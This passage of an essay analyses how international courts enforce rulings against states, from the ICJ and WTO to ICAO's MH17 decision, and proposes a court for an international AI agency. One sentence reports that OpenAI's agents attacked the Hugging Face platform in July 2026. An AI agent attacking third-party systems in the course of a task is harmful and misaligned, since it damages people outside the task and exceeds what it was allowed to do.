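A comparison over time avoids some of these problems. Before the Maastricht Treaty, when a second judgment carried no penalty, the Court gave about four second judgments a year, and the Community had at most 12 members. From 2000 to 2016, with up to 28 members, it gave fewer than two a year. Penalties may have made governments comply sooner after the first judgment. But the Commission's reluctance to bring second cases would produce the same drop, and it seems to be a large part of the explanation, since states were ignoring about a hundred judgments each year.

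Poland's cases show the same selection effect within one country. The government complied with the Court's order on the retirement law within weeks, so that dispute does not appear in the statistics on penalties. It held out over the muzzle law, where it had more to lose, and the Court imposed a penalty of a million euros a day. A study of only the penalised cases would find that penalties worked slowly and only partly in Poland, and would miss the quick compliance over the retirement law.

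Falkner suspects that the weak record also reinforces itself. If states comply slowly after expensive lawsuits, the Commission has less reason to sue, and when it sues less, governments have less reason to comply. She recommends higher penalties but considers speed more important, because a government can ignore a penalty that it expects to come after the next election.

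## International courts that cannot collect from a state

The Commission could deduct Poland's penalties from EU funds because the EU owes its members money every year. Most international organisations are funded by their members and owe them little, so their courts would have little to deduct a penalty from even if they could impose one. When a government ignores such a court's judgment, the winning party has only the remedies the treaty provides, which may be a vote in the UN Security Council, permission to retaliate, or none at all.

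### The International Court of Justice and the veto

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the UN's court for disputes between states. It can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Of the UN's 193 members, 74 have done so for disputes in general, and hundreds of treaties give the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about their terms.

Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges a state to comply with ICJ judgments in cases to which it is a party. If it doesn't, the other party can turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". According to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025), the Council has never done so. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, even one about its own conduct.

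Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States disputed the ICJ's jurisdiction, lost on that point, and stopped taking part in the case. On 27 June 1986 the judges found that it had used force unlawfully and must stop and pay compensation. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, where 11 of the 15 members voted in October for a resolution urging compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly, which cannot bind states, then made the same appeal by 94 votes to 3. The United States never paid, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government that wanted American aid dropped the claim before the judges had set a sum. The ICJ still applies the judgment's test for when a state is responsible for the actions of an armed group it supports.

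Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Constanze Schulte, who counted only three other judgments that states had openly defied. In two of them, the winning side held property that the loser wanted back. Albania refused from 1949 to compensate Britain for warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. Britain and its allies held about a tonne and a half of Albanian gold recovered from Nazi Germany, and released it in the 1990s after Albania agreed to pay two million dollars. Iran ignored a 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran, then freed them in January 1981 in a deal that released billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. No ICJ rule provided for this pressure, but it worked much like set-off.

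Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine sued it at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia was using false claims of genocide to justify the war. On 16 March the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued the war. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, who rejected the order, saying that the ICJ needs both parties' consent and "there can be no consent here".

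The spokesman's objection was partly right. In February 2024 the ICJ held that the Genocide Convention gave it no power to judge Russia's use of force, and kept only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide. Russia still had a duty to obey the order while it applied, but a government that receives a similar order in future can point out that the ICJ later rejected the jurisdiction on which this one rested. The case did rally other governments, and 32 states applied to intervene (ICJ, 2024).

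### How often states obey the ICJ

Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, reports a warning from the ICJ's registrar that compliance is hard to measure because official statements may not match conduct and a judgment's effects may appear only years later. The table gives the main counts. Garay and colleagues report both of Paulson's figures and the researcher Matei Alexianu's figure for interim orders. The last row is from Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026).

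| What the study counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgments (Paulson) | 1946 to 1987 | Full compliance in 80% |
| Final judgments (Paulson) | 1987 to 2004 | Full compliance in 60% |
| 13 final judgments (Webb) | Roughly 2013 to 2023 | 5 full, 4 partial, 4 no compliance |
| Interim orders (Alexianu) | Up to 2023 | Around 50%, and falling |
| Orders to report on compliance (Völkerrechtsblog) | Since 2001 | 100% |

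The decline in the first three rows is less certain than it looks. Webb lists five judgments between 1987 and 2004 that earlier studies had marked down for poor compliance. If those five are the 40% that Paulson did not count as complied with, his percentage rests on about a dozen cases, and one more case of compliance would have raised it by eight points. The result also depends on when the researcher checks. El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border in 2006, 14 years after the ICJ had drawn it, so a study in 2000 would have counted the judgment as a failure and one in 2010 as a success.

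Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, reads the same years more favourably, finding substantial, if imperfect, compliance with almost all judgments since the Nicaragua judgment. He also disputes the common view that a state is likely to ignore a ruling if it never clearly consented to the case. Paulson linked a state's compliance directly to its willingness to appear. Later evidence somewhat supports Paulson. Kenya withdrew from a case over its sea border with Somalia, lost in 2021, and rejected the judgment.

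Some states pay even though no one can force them to. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars in five yearly instalments for war damage, and Uganda paid the first on time. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica 378,890.59 dollars in 2018 for environmental damage on their border.

The last two rows of the table show that governments send the ICJ the reports it asks for, even when they ignore what it told them to do. Filing a report takes little effort, and failing to file one would be an obvious breach. Myanmar filed twelve reports on its treatment of the Rohingya minority, and the ICJ published all of them, almost 1,600 pages, in January 2026. A rule in force since February requires the court to publish such reports unless a party objects and the judges agree with the objection. Other governments can then check the reports, but publication doesn't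 make anyone comply.

Garay and colleagues propose a stronger remedy. They argue that because states may no longer settle disputes by force, all states have an interest in peaceful settlement, so a state that ignores an ICJ judgment wrongs all the others. Any of them could respond with countermeasures, meaning steps that would normally break international law, such as suspending a treaty. The proposal would avoid the Security Council veto, but no court has adopted it, and nobody would decide how much retaliation was enough. Powerful states would also find it easier to use than weak ones, an objection that Garay and colleagues discuss.

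### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which polices agreed limits on tariffs and other trade barriers, does set a limit on retaliation:

1. A panel rules on the complaint, and the losing state gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
2. If it doesn't, the winner may ask to raise tariffs on the loser's goods or suspend other trade benefits.
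3. Arbitrators cap the retaliation at the value of the trade that the winner is losing.
4. The members approve it unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse.

The threat of retaliation alone can be enough to make a state comply. In December 2015 arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate against about a billion dollars of American trade a year over US rules on labelling the origin of meat. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork eleven days later. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, the United States instead paid Brazil 147 million dollars a year from 2010 not to retaliate, and a final 300 million in 2014, while it kept subsidising its own farmers.

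How well retaliation works depends on the winner's size, because tariffs also raise prices for the winner's own consumers. Antigua and Barbuda, a country of under 100,000 people, won a case over American restrictions on online gambling. Higher tariffs on American goods would have hurt the islanders far more than the United States, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and patents, up to a value of 21 million dollars a year. Antigua does not appear to have used this right. Retaliation also covers only the future, so the losing state pays nothing for the years before the authorisation.

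The United States then disabled the system. A losing state could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. All WTO members must agree on appointments, and from 2017 the United States refused to fill any vacancy, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers. On 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear an appeal. In a 2020 report quoted by Garay and colleagues, the US trade office objected in particular that treating past rulings as precedent took away members' right to interpret the agreements.

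A state that loses a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to a body with no judges. The ruling then never becomes final, so the winner can't get permission to retaliate. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. In 2021 the EU passed a law that lets it retaliate against a state that blocks a ruling this way. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined them, and the arrangement binds only governments that were already willing to have appeals decided.

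### Flight MH17 and the aviation council

A missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, has its own sanctions. In the text on the legal database PacLII, they work as follows:

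- ICAO's Council, made up of 36 states, decides disputes that negotiation can't settle. States involved in a dispute may not vote on it (Article 84).
- An appeal suspends the decision, unless it concerns whether an airline is following the treaty (Article 86).
- Every member must close its airspace to an airline that the Council finds to be defying a final decision (Article 87).
- The Assembly, in which all members sit, must suspend the votes of a state found in default (Article 88).

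Article 87 is the strongest of these, because each state can apply it at its own border without the defiant government's help. But it covers only airlines, so in a dispute about a missile, the only penalty left is the loss of votes.

Russia left the proceedings in June 2024 and denied that ICAO had jurisdiction (Meduza, *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing*, 2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO described this as the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The Council issued its reasoned decision on 30 June and told Russia to negotiate over reparations (Dougherty, *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack*, 2025).

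On 18 September Russia appealed to the ICJ, and the appeal suspended the decision. It was the first case Russia had brought there. Russia said that appealing did not mean recognising what the Council had done (Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal*). It filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The head of its foreign ministry's legal department expected the Dutch and Australian replies next, then a long oral stage (РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026)). The ministry was still promoting the case in November (ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026)), and the ICJ does not appear to have ruled by early December. Until it rules, nobody can hold Russia in default under Article 88.

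Russia mainly argues that Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war, stops the whole treaty from applying in armed conflict. The Council read Article 89 more narrowly, as protecting only force that the UN Charter or the laws of war permit. Russia's reading would remove the protection of airliners in the places where a missile is most likely to hit one. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, adds that a state should not gain from a war it started. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative ruling has called Russia the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

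Russia also correctly objects that the Council consists of government representatives. The ICJ made the same observation in 2020, in a case about air restrictions that four Arab states had imposed on Qatar, but it let the Council continue with Qatar's complaint. An appeal to independent judges partly answers the objection, though it also gives the losing state several years' delay.

The decision has had some effect outside ICAO's procedure. The European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible in July 2025, and the governments of Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine cite both findings when calling on Russia to cooperate (Government.nl, *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States*, 2026). Russia had lost its Council seat in 2022 and failed to win it back in September 2025, when the EU opposed it over the invasion and MH17 (Goncharova, *Russia fails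 to regain seat on UN aviation body amid EU opposition*, 2025). Other governments could thus reduce Russia's influence by voting against it, without waiting for the appeal.

### The tribunal that its members closed

The Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, had a tribunal in Windhoek that also heard cases from private people. On 28 November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe was seizing. The judges found that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to its courts and discriminated against them by race. They ordered Zimbabwe to leave the remaining farmers on their land and compensate three it had already evicted.

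Zimbabwe refused to comply and argued that too few states had ratified the tribunal's founding protocol. But it had taken part in the case, and a review commissioned by the bloc's governments confirmed the tribunal's authority. The tribunal reported the refusal to the heads of government, who could have acted against Zimbabwe. Instead they barred the tribunal from taking new cases in August 2010, and the following year decided not to reappoint or replace its judges. They later agreed that any new tribunal would hear only disputes between states, which would exclude individuals like Campbell.

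The farmers had more success in South Africa. In 2013 its Constitutional Court let them enforce an order for legal costs that the tribunal had made against Zimbabwe. In 2015 the creditors forced the auction of a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean government. Diplomatic immunity did not protect the house because the government had rented it out commercially. The sum was small, but national courts in another member state had enforced a debt against a government that rejected the ruling. In 2018 the Constitutional Court also held that South Africa's president had acted unlawfully by helping to suspend the tribunal, but the tribunal was not restored.

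### The award that China rejected

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a state start arbitration over most disputes without the other side's agreement. The Philippines did so against China in January 2013. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the arbitrators could not decide. The arbitrators went ahead with the questions they thought they could decide, and on 12 July 2016 they ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, and that it had violated the Philippines' rights in its own waters.

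China declared the 2016 South China Sea arbitration award null and void. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the award binding but has no body to enforce it. Chinese ships have since used water cannon against Philippine vessels, and in September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef where it had kept Filipino fishermen out.

The Philippines also did not press the award at first. President Rodrigo Duterte set it aside in 2016 in return for better relations, and China let some fishermen back to the shoal for a time. His successor took it up again, and a 2024 law set out the country's maritime zones. The United States adopted the award's main findings as policy in 2020, and Australia, Britain, France and Germany cited it in letters to the UN that rejected China's claims. None of this has made China withdraw its ships, but China has not been able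 to get those governments to treat its claims as lawful.

Russia rejected an arbitration under the same convention but later paid anyway. It seized the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise in 2013 and refused to take part in the case the Netherlands brought. The arbitrators awarded the Netherlands 5.4 million euros, and Russia paid 2.7 million in a 2019 settlement. Russia had much less at stake in that case than China has in the South China Sea.

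### Compared with the EU, part by part

| Part of the system | The EU in Poland's case | The other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The Commission | Usually another state |
| Consent | Given by joining | Given by joining, except at the ICJ |
| Financial pressure | Daily penalty, payable to the EU | Compensation, or retaliation at the WTO |
| Collection | Set-off | Left to the loser, or to whoever holds its property |
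| Loss of votes | Only if all other members agree | Compulsory at ICAO after a default |
| National courts | Must put the ruling above national law | Depends on each country's law |

ICAO's rule on suspending a state's vote would be easier to apply than Article 7 of the EU treaty, because no single ally could block it. But losing that vote would matter little in an assembly of 193 states, whereas one vote in the EU can stop a sanctions package or a budget.

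The greatest difference is that the EU pays its member states money from which it can deduct unpaid penalties. ICAO pays governments hardly any money, so a government that defies it has little income to lose. The WTO instead lets the winning state restrict the loser's access to its market, which works for Canada but not for Antigua. Even so, collecting money did not settle the hardest EU disputes. Hungary's government kept its asylum rules, much as China kept its ships in the South China Sea after the ruling against it.

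The EU also has a permanent plaintiff, the Commission. The ICJ has partly made up for lacking one by letting The Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although Myanmar's acts had not directly harmed The Gambia. But a government must still volunteer to sue and accept the diplomatic consequences.

Enforcement depends on national judges as much as on money. In 2004 the ICJ told the United States to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush wanted state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the judgment was not binding law in American courts. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. EU law, by contrast, requires national judges to apply the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

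The EU's court is also harder to leave without judges than the WTO's. All 27 governments must agree on its judges, so in principle one of them could refuse every candidate, as the United States did at the WTO. But under the court's statute, a judge whose term has expired stays in office until a successor takes over.

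## What a court or arbitration panel of an AI agency would need

Few proposals for an AI agency explain who would decide whether a member had broken its rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an international AI agreement needs rules, an institution that resolves disputes and penalises violations, and technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and inspections. Like much of the research, it covers only the technical means.

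### Disputes in the existing proposals

The most detailed text is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. The draft has no court. Article XI handles disputes as follows:

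1. A member that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, the agency's director-general and its Executive Council.
2. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to adjudicate, and can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at a day's notice.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes.

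The United States and China would be the Council's first members. The draft's commentary says no AI agreement would work without both countries, which is probably true. But a challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the two states with the most advanced AI could each block an inspection at home.

Scher and colleagues took much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which is much stricter about inspections than about disputes. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under Article XIV, which covers disputes, states must negotiate, the Council may offer help and suggest a deadline, and a case reaches the ICJ only if both sides agree. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so governments may leave even a strong right unused if none wants to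 accuse another.

Article XVII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends any dispute about the Statute that negotiation can't settle to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another method. But most inspections take place under separate agreements with each state, which send disputes to three arbitrators. The state and the agency choose one each, and those two choose the third. The arbitrators can't review the most important decision, a finding by the agency's Board of Governors that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board consists of 35 governments, so an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would have governments rule on compliance.

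Other proposals cover disputes more briefly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, leaves them to consultation and the peaceful means listed in the UN Charter. The summary of *A Narrow Path*, later published by Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, relies on international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing under rivalry between states but does not describe how those institutions would decide a dispute. The Canadian think tank CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* lists "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes" among the bodies that states could create. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from the WTO's dispute system, though that system has had no working appeals body since 2019.

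A 2023 plan would avoid lawsuits against states. An international body would certify countries whose regulators met common standards, and members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The body could punish a breach by withdrawing a country's certificate. But the country would surely contest that decision, so the plan would still need someone to hear appeals.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

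No government has agreed to anything like this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), only one international instrument on AI is binding, and only on states that ratify it. That instrument, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

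Later in the year several governments and AI companies endorsed a French-led declaration on sharing information and warning of serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes a law professor who expects the declaration to fail because it is voluntary. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for a framework with independent oversight of AI by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. More than 30 political leaders support an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Nobody has negotiated a court for such an agency, so we can only work out its design from precedents.

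### Which cases, and who may bring them

A treaty can make the court's jurisdiction compulsory for every member or let each state consent case by case. If consent is needed each time, a state that knows it is in breach will refuse. But compulsory jurisdiction over everything might keep the major powers from joining, because AI affects their security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security. An agreement to limit advanced AI could not include such exemptions, since the same data centre can train both civilian and military models.

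As a compromise, the court could have compulsory jurisdiction over only a few factual questions: whether a state declared its data centres, admitted inspectors on time and kept its training runs under the limit. Broader questions could go to negotiation, such as whether a research project "would materially advance toward" superintelligence, the test in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But a government could then break the research ban with little risk of a ruling, which matters because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips.

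An AI court would need authority to finish cases about what a state did before it left the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long and members would need time to react if an outsider started to catch up. Most of the 86 agreements it uses for comparison require longer notice. Every infringement case over Poland's judges lasted longer than four months, so without that authority a state that expected to lose could withdraw before the ruling.

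The agency itself should be able to sue, because governments rarely want to sue each other. It may hold back for political reasons, as the Commission did over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, so member states could have the right to sue if the agency has not acted within, say, 30 days.

States would also need a way to sue the agency. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency's technical staff can change the legal limits and redefine restricted research, subject to the Council's veto. A member will eventually claim that the staff have exceeded their powers. If no international judge can hear the claim, a national court may decide it instead, as constitutional courts in Germany and Poland did with claims about EU decisions.

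If the agency shut down a data centre by mistake, companies would suffer the direct losses. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* suggested giving the regulator the off switch and letting companies sue it for damages if it used the switch needlessly. The threat of lawsuits would make an agency more careful, though fear of large claims could make it hesitate in an emergency.

Individuals matter mostly as whistleblowers. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids retaliation against them, but only a member state can raise a complaint. An engineer punished by her own government would have to persuade a foreign government to take up her case. She would be better protected if she could go to the court herself.

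### Evidence from inspectors and spies

Most of the evidence would come from inspectors, cameras, power meters and intelligence services. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency can also rerun a computation that a data centre has declared and check that the result matches, a kind of proof that nuclear inspectors lack. If a state disputed the result, a panel could have other experts repeat the test.

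Reruns don't help when a state has hidden a site, and the easiest breach to prove is then a refusal to admit inspectors. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected sites in North Korea, and North Korea refused. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its obligations without having to prove what the sites contained. An AI treaty could likewise make refusing access or deleting a data centre's records a breach in itself.

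The treaty must also settle how far judges may review the inspectors' findings. If nobody can review a finding, as at the IAEA, a state has no defence against a mistake. If judges re-examine all the evidence, the case will take months and depend on technical questions that most judges can't assess. As a compromise, judges could accept the inspectors' measurements unless the state shows an error, and check whether the inspectors followed fair procedures and whether their conclusion follows from the measurements.

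Secret intelligence is harder to deal with. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China, but not other members, a right to everything the agency collects, so a third country could face accusations based on material it had never seen. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in its 2013 *Kadi* judgment. The EU had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets because a UN committee had linked him to terrorism. The Court held that judges must be able to check the reasons for such a freeze against evidence. They may examine secret material that the person affected can't see, as long as he receives a summary where possible. The EU had produced no evidence, so the Court did not uphold the freeze. An AI court could use the same method if the intelligence services trusted its judges.

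### Orders within days

A court or arbitration panel would need to act quickly, because an order to stop a training run is useless once the run has finished. A single judge ordered a halt to the Białowieża logging within a week. Under International Chamber of Commerce rules, an emergency arbitrator normally takes up a case within two days and decides within 15. At the Olympic Games, a team of sports arbitrators is on site and aims to decide within 24 hours.

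An AI court should lean towards ordering a halt to a training run, because a wrong refusal could do more harm than a wrong halt. Suppose a judge wrongly halts a run on 100,000 chips for two weeks. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 leading chips at about 500,000 dollars, so 100,000 would cost roughly 3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, two idle weeks waste about 30 million dollars of their value, plus whatever the delay costs the developer. The developer can save the half-trained model and resume later. If the judge wrongly refuses to halt the run, the state may finish a dangerous model, and anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them without limit.

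One judge on duty could order a training run halted for up to 14 days, and a panel could confirm or lift the order after hearing both sides. To discourage careless requests, the treaty could make the agency or state that asked for the order pay compensation if the panel found the order unjustified.

Speed also matters because Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member take Protective Actions on its own, as a last resort, against an imminent attempt to build superintelligence. The Council reviews these actions. According to the commentary, the short deadlines are meant to persuade members to wait for a ruling first. A court that took months to rule would leave the decision to act to whichever states had the means to strike.

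### Remedies

Some remedies need the guilty state's cooperation, such as deleting a model, surrendering chips or admitting inspectors. Other members can carry out the rest, such as refusing to sell it chips. The list in Article XI includes both kinds but does not link the two, and it has no daily penalty. A court could order a state to shut a data centre by a set date and name the benefit it would lose for each week of delay. Portugal's penalty over nature sites falls with each site the country protects. A court could likewise set a separate sum for each undeclared data centre, so that a government gains from every step towards compliance.

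### What could replace set-off

An AI agency would probably spend its budget on inspectors and pay its members little, so it would need something else to withhold.

Each member could pay a deposit when it joined, and the court could draw penalties from it. Economists have suggested such deposits for climate agreements. The closest precedent is the 1981 deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. It put one billion dollars of Iranian money into an account to pay Americans who won awards from a new claims tribunal, and it required Iran to top up the account whenever it fell below 500 million. Americans have received more than two billion dollars through the tribunal. But Iran stopped restoring the minimum balance after 1992, and the tribunal ruled in 2000 that this broke the agreement.

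A deposit makes collection certain until it runs out, and then the agency depends on the state's cooperation again. Two years of penalties at a million euros a day would come to 730 million euros. A deposit of 0.05% of annual output would be about 15 billion dollars for the United States, which is probably less than the cost of one of the largest data centres now under construction. It could cover ordinary penalties but would not stop a great power that believed it was about to win an AI race. The government of the country where the bank is based could also freeze the account or release the money. The agency could reduce this risk by dividing the deposits among several countries, and it would have to keep a departing member's deposit until all cases against that member had ended.

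The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the sale of AI chips to members and presumes that sales to anyone else will be refused, which makes access to chips a reason to join. It also envisages devices that would let the Council switch chips off remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such mechanisms don't yet exist in a form a regulator could rely on, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that owners could probably bypass current versions. Finke describes a related idea, in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but his analysis assumes that they won't.

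More simply, the agency could put shared chips in data centres it runs in several countries and close a member's account if it ignores a ruling. This would work mainly against countries that import their chips. American companies design most AI chips, and China is building up its own production, so the threat would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

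**Access to models.** A suspension of access to AI models is hard to limit to its intended targets. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. An agency that cut off a whole country would also cut off hospitals and companies that had broken no rules, and it could not withdraw a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

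The supplier might also stop sharing. *Treaty-Following AI* lists continued enforcement of promises to share AI's benefits among the hurdles for such agreements. If a government or company could end access for its own reasons, members would have less incentive to comply with the court. The agency would need its own chips or long contracts with suppliers.

The agency could license data centres or developers and suspend the licences of those that broke the rules. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a plan for a shared test facility in Finland, proposes a small version of this. A breach of the licence terms could lead to an audit, suspended access or exclusion, and disputes would go first to mediation and then to arbitrators or a court. But exclusion matters only to someone who needs the facility. Similarly, a licence would have value internationally only if other countries refused to deal with developers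 that lacked one.

**Trade limits.** Members could impose trade limits at their own borders, without the guilty state's help. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that had not joined. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr have proposed, according to PYMNTS, that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil and the EU's members let AI companies into their combined markets only if they pass safety tests and independent audits. Trade limits also hurt the countries that impose them, and a large economy can retaliate. A court ruling would give all members the same reason to act on the same day, so no government would have to accuse a powerful state alone.

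Deposits and trade limits seem the most useful combination. An agency could introduce both without new technology, and trade limits could still put pressure on a state after its deposit had run out.

### Penalties on states or on companies

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies can be fined for breaking the Act's rules on these models, withholding documents or refusing access to a model. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros risks a fine of up to 600 million, equal to 600 days of the highest daily penalty Poland faced. It can appeal to the EU's courts, but unlike a state it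 risks losing its assets if it ignores a final fine.

Companies also have more reason than governments to stay on good terms with a regulator. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This is weak evidence for the effect of fines, since OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly.

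The EU can collect fines from AI companies because they want to sell in its market. An agency has no market, so it would need members' courts to collect its fines. The law of the sea provides a model. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the deep ocean floor, and a special chamber of judges hears disputes between states, the Authority and the mining companies. Every member state must enforce the chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court. The chamber has hardly been tested, but this rule is the closest thing outside the EU to national judges' duty to apply the Court of Justice's rulings. The agency could also use arbitration. If companies had to accept it as a condition of their licence, the agency could probably enforce awards against their property in more than 170 countries, under a 1958 treaty on foreign arbitral awards.

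Fines on companies fail if the government is behind the breach. It can run the project in a military laboratory, order the company not to comply or reimburse it for the fine. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) sensibly suggests that national or EU courts deal with companies, and that a case move to the international level only if a state is suspected of breaking the rules itself or failing to enforce them. Many cases would then end with a fine on a company, without a government having to admit breaking a treaty.

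### A standing court or arbitrators

| | Standing court | Arbitrators chosen for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Judges are available at once | Appointments take weeks, unless some arbitrators are on call |
| Secrecy | Hearings are normally public | Hearings can be private |
| Expertise | Mostly lawyers, who need technical advisers | The parties can choose engineers |
| Consistency | Earlier rulings guide later ones | Panels can contradict each other |
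| Political pressure | Governments can block appointments or close the court | A state can refuse to appoint its arbitrator or choose a loyal one |

Investment disputes show that arbitration panels can decide similar cases differently. After Argentina's financial crisis of 2001, American companies brought claims under the same treaty. In 2005 one panel rejected Argentina's defence that it had acted out of necessity, and in 2006 another accepted it for part of the crisis. Governments are now drafting a statute for a permanent investment tribunal, but setting one up is slow. Their working group discussed the idea in January 2020, according to UNCITRAL's *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2025), and was still working on the statute in March 2026, according to its *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026). AI could change a great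 deal in six years, which is an argument for starting with arbitrators.

An AI treaty could send technical questions to a neutral expert, such as an engineer, and legal ones to a court of arbitration, as the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan does. From 2022 the expert and the court under that treaty heard cases about the same two dams at once, because the two countries disagreed about which should decide. An AI treaty would need to give one person the final say on which body hears each case.

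The law of the sea also shows how to combine arbitration with quick orders. If the parties have not set up their panel within two weeks, a permanent tribunal in Hamburg can issue interim orders. In 2013 it ordered Russia to release the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise about a month after the Netherlands asked. An AI agency could have a few permanent judges for urgent orders and appeals on points of law, and use arbitrators from an approved list to establish the facts.

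The need for secrecy is a reason to use arbitrators, since a state would more readily show its chip records to three people with security clearance than to a public court. But other governments are unlikely to impose trade limits to enforce a ruling they can't read. The panel could keep the evidence sealed and publish its order with a summary of the reasons.

A mixed system of arbitrators and permanent judges would be harder to disable. The president of the ICJ could appoint an arbitrator if a state refused to do so, as the IAEA's agreements already allow. Permanent judges could stay in office until governments agreed on their successors, as at the Court of Justice. Interest on the members' deposits could pay for the court, so that no government could close it by withholding its contribution.

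## An AI agency's court against a member that refuses to comply

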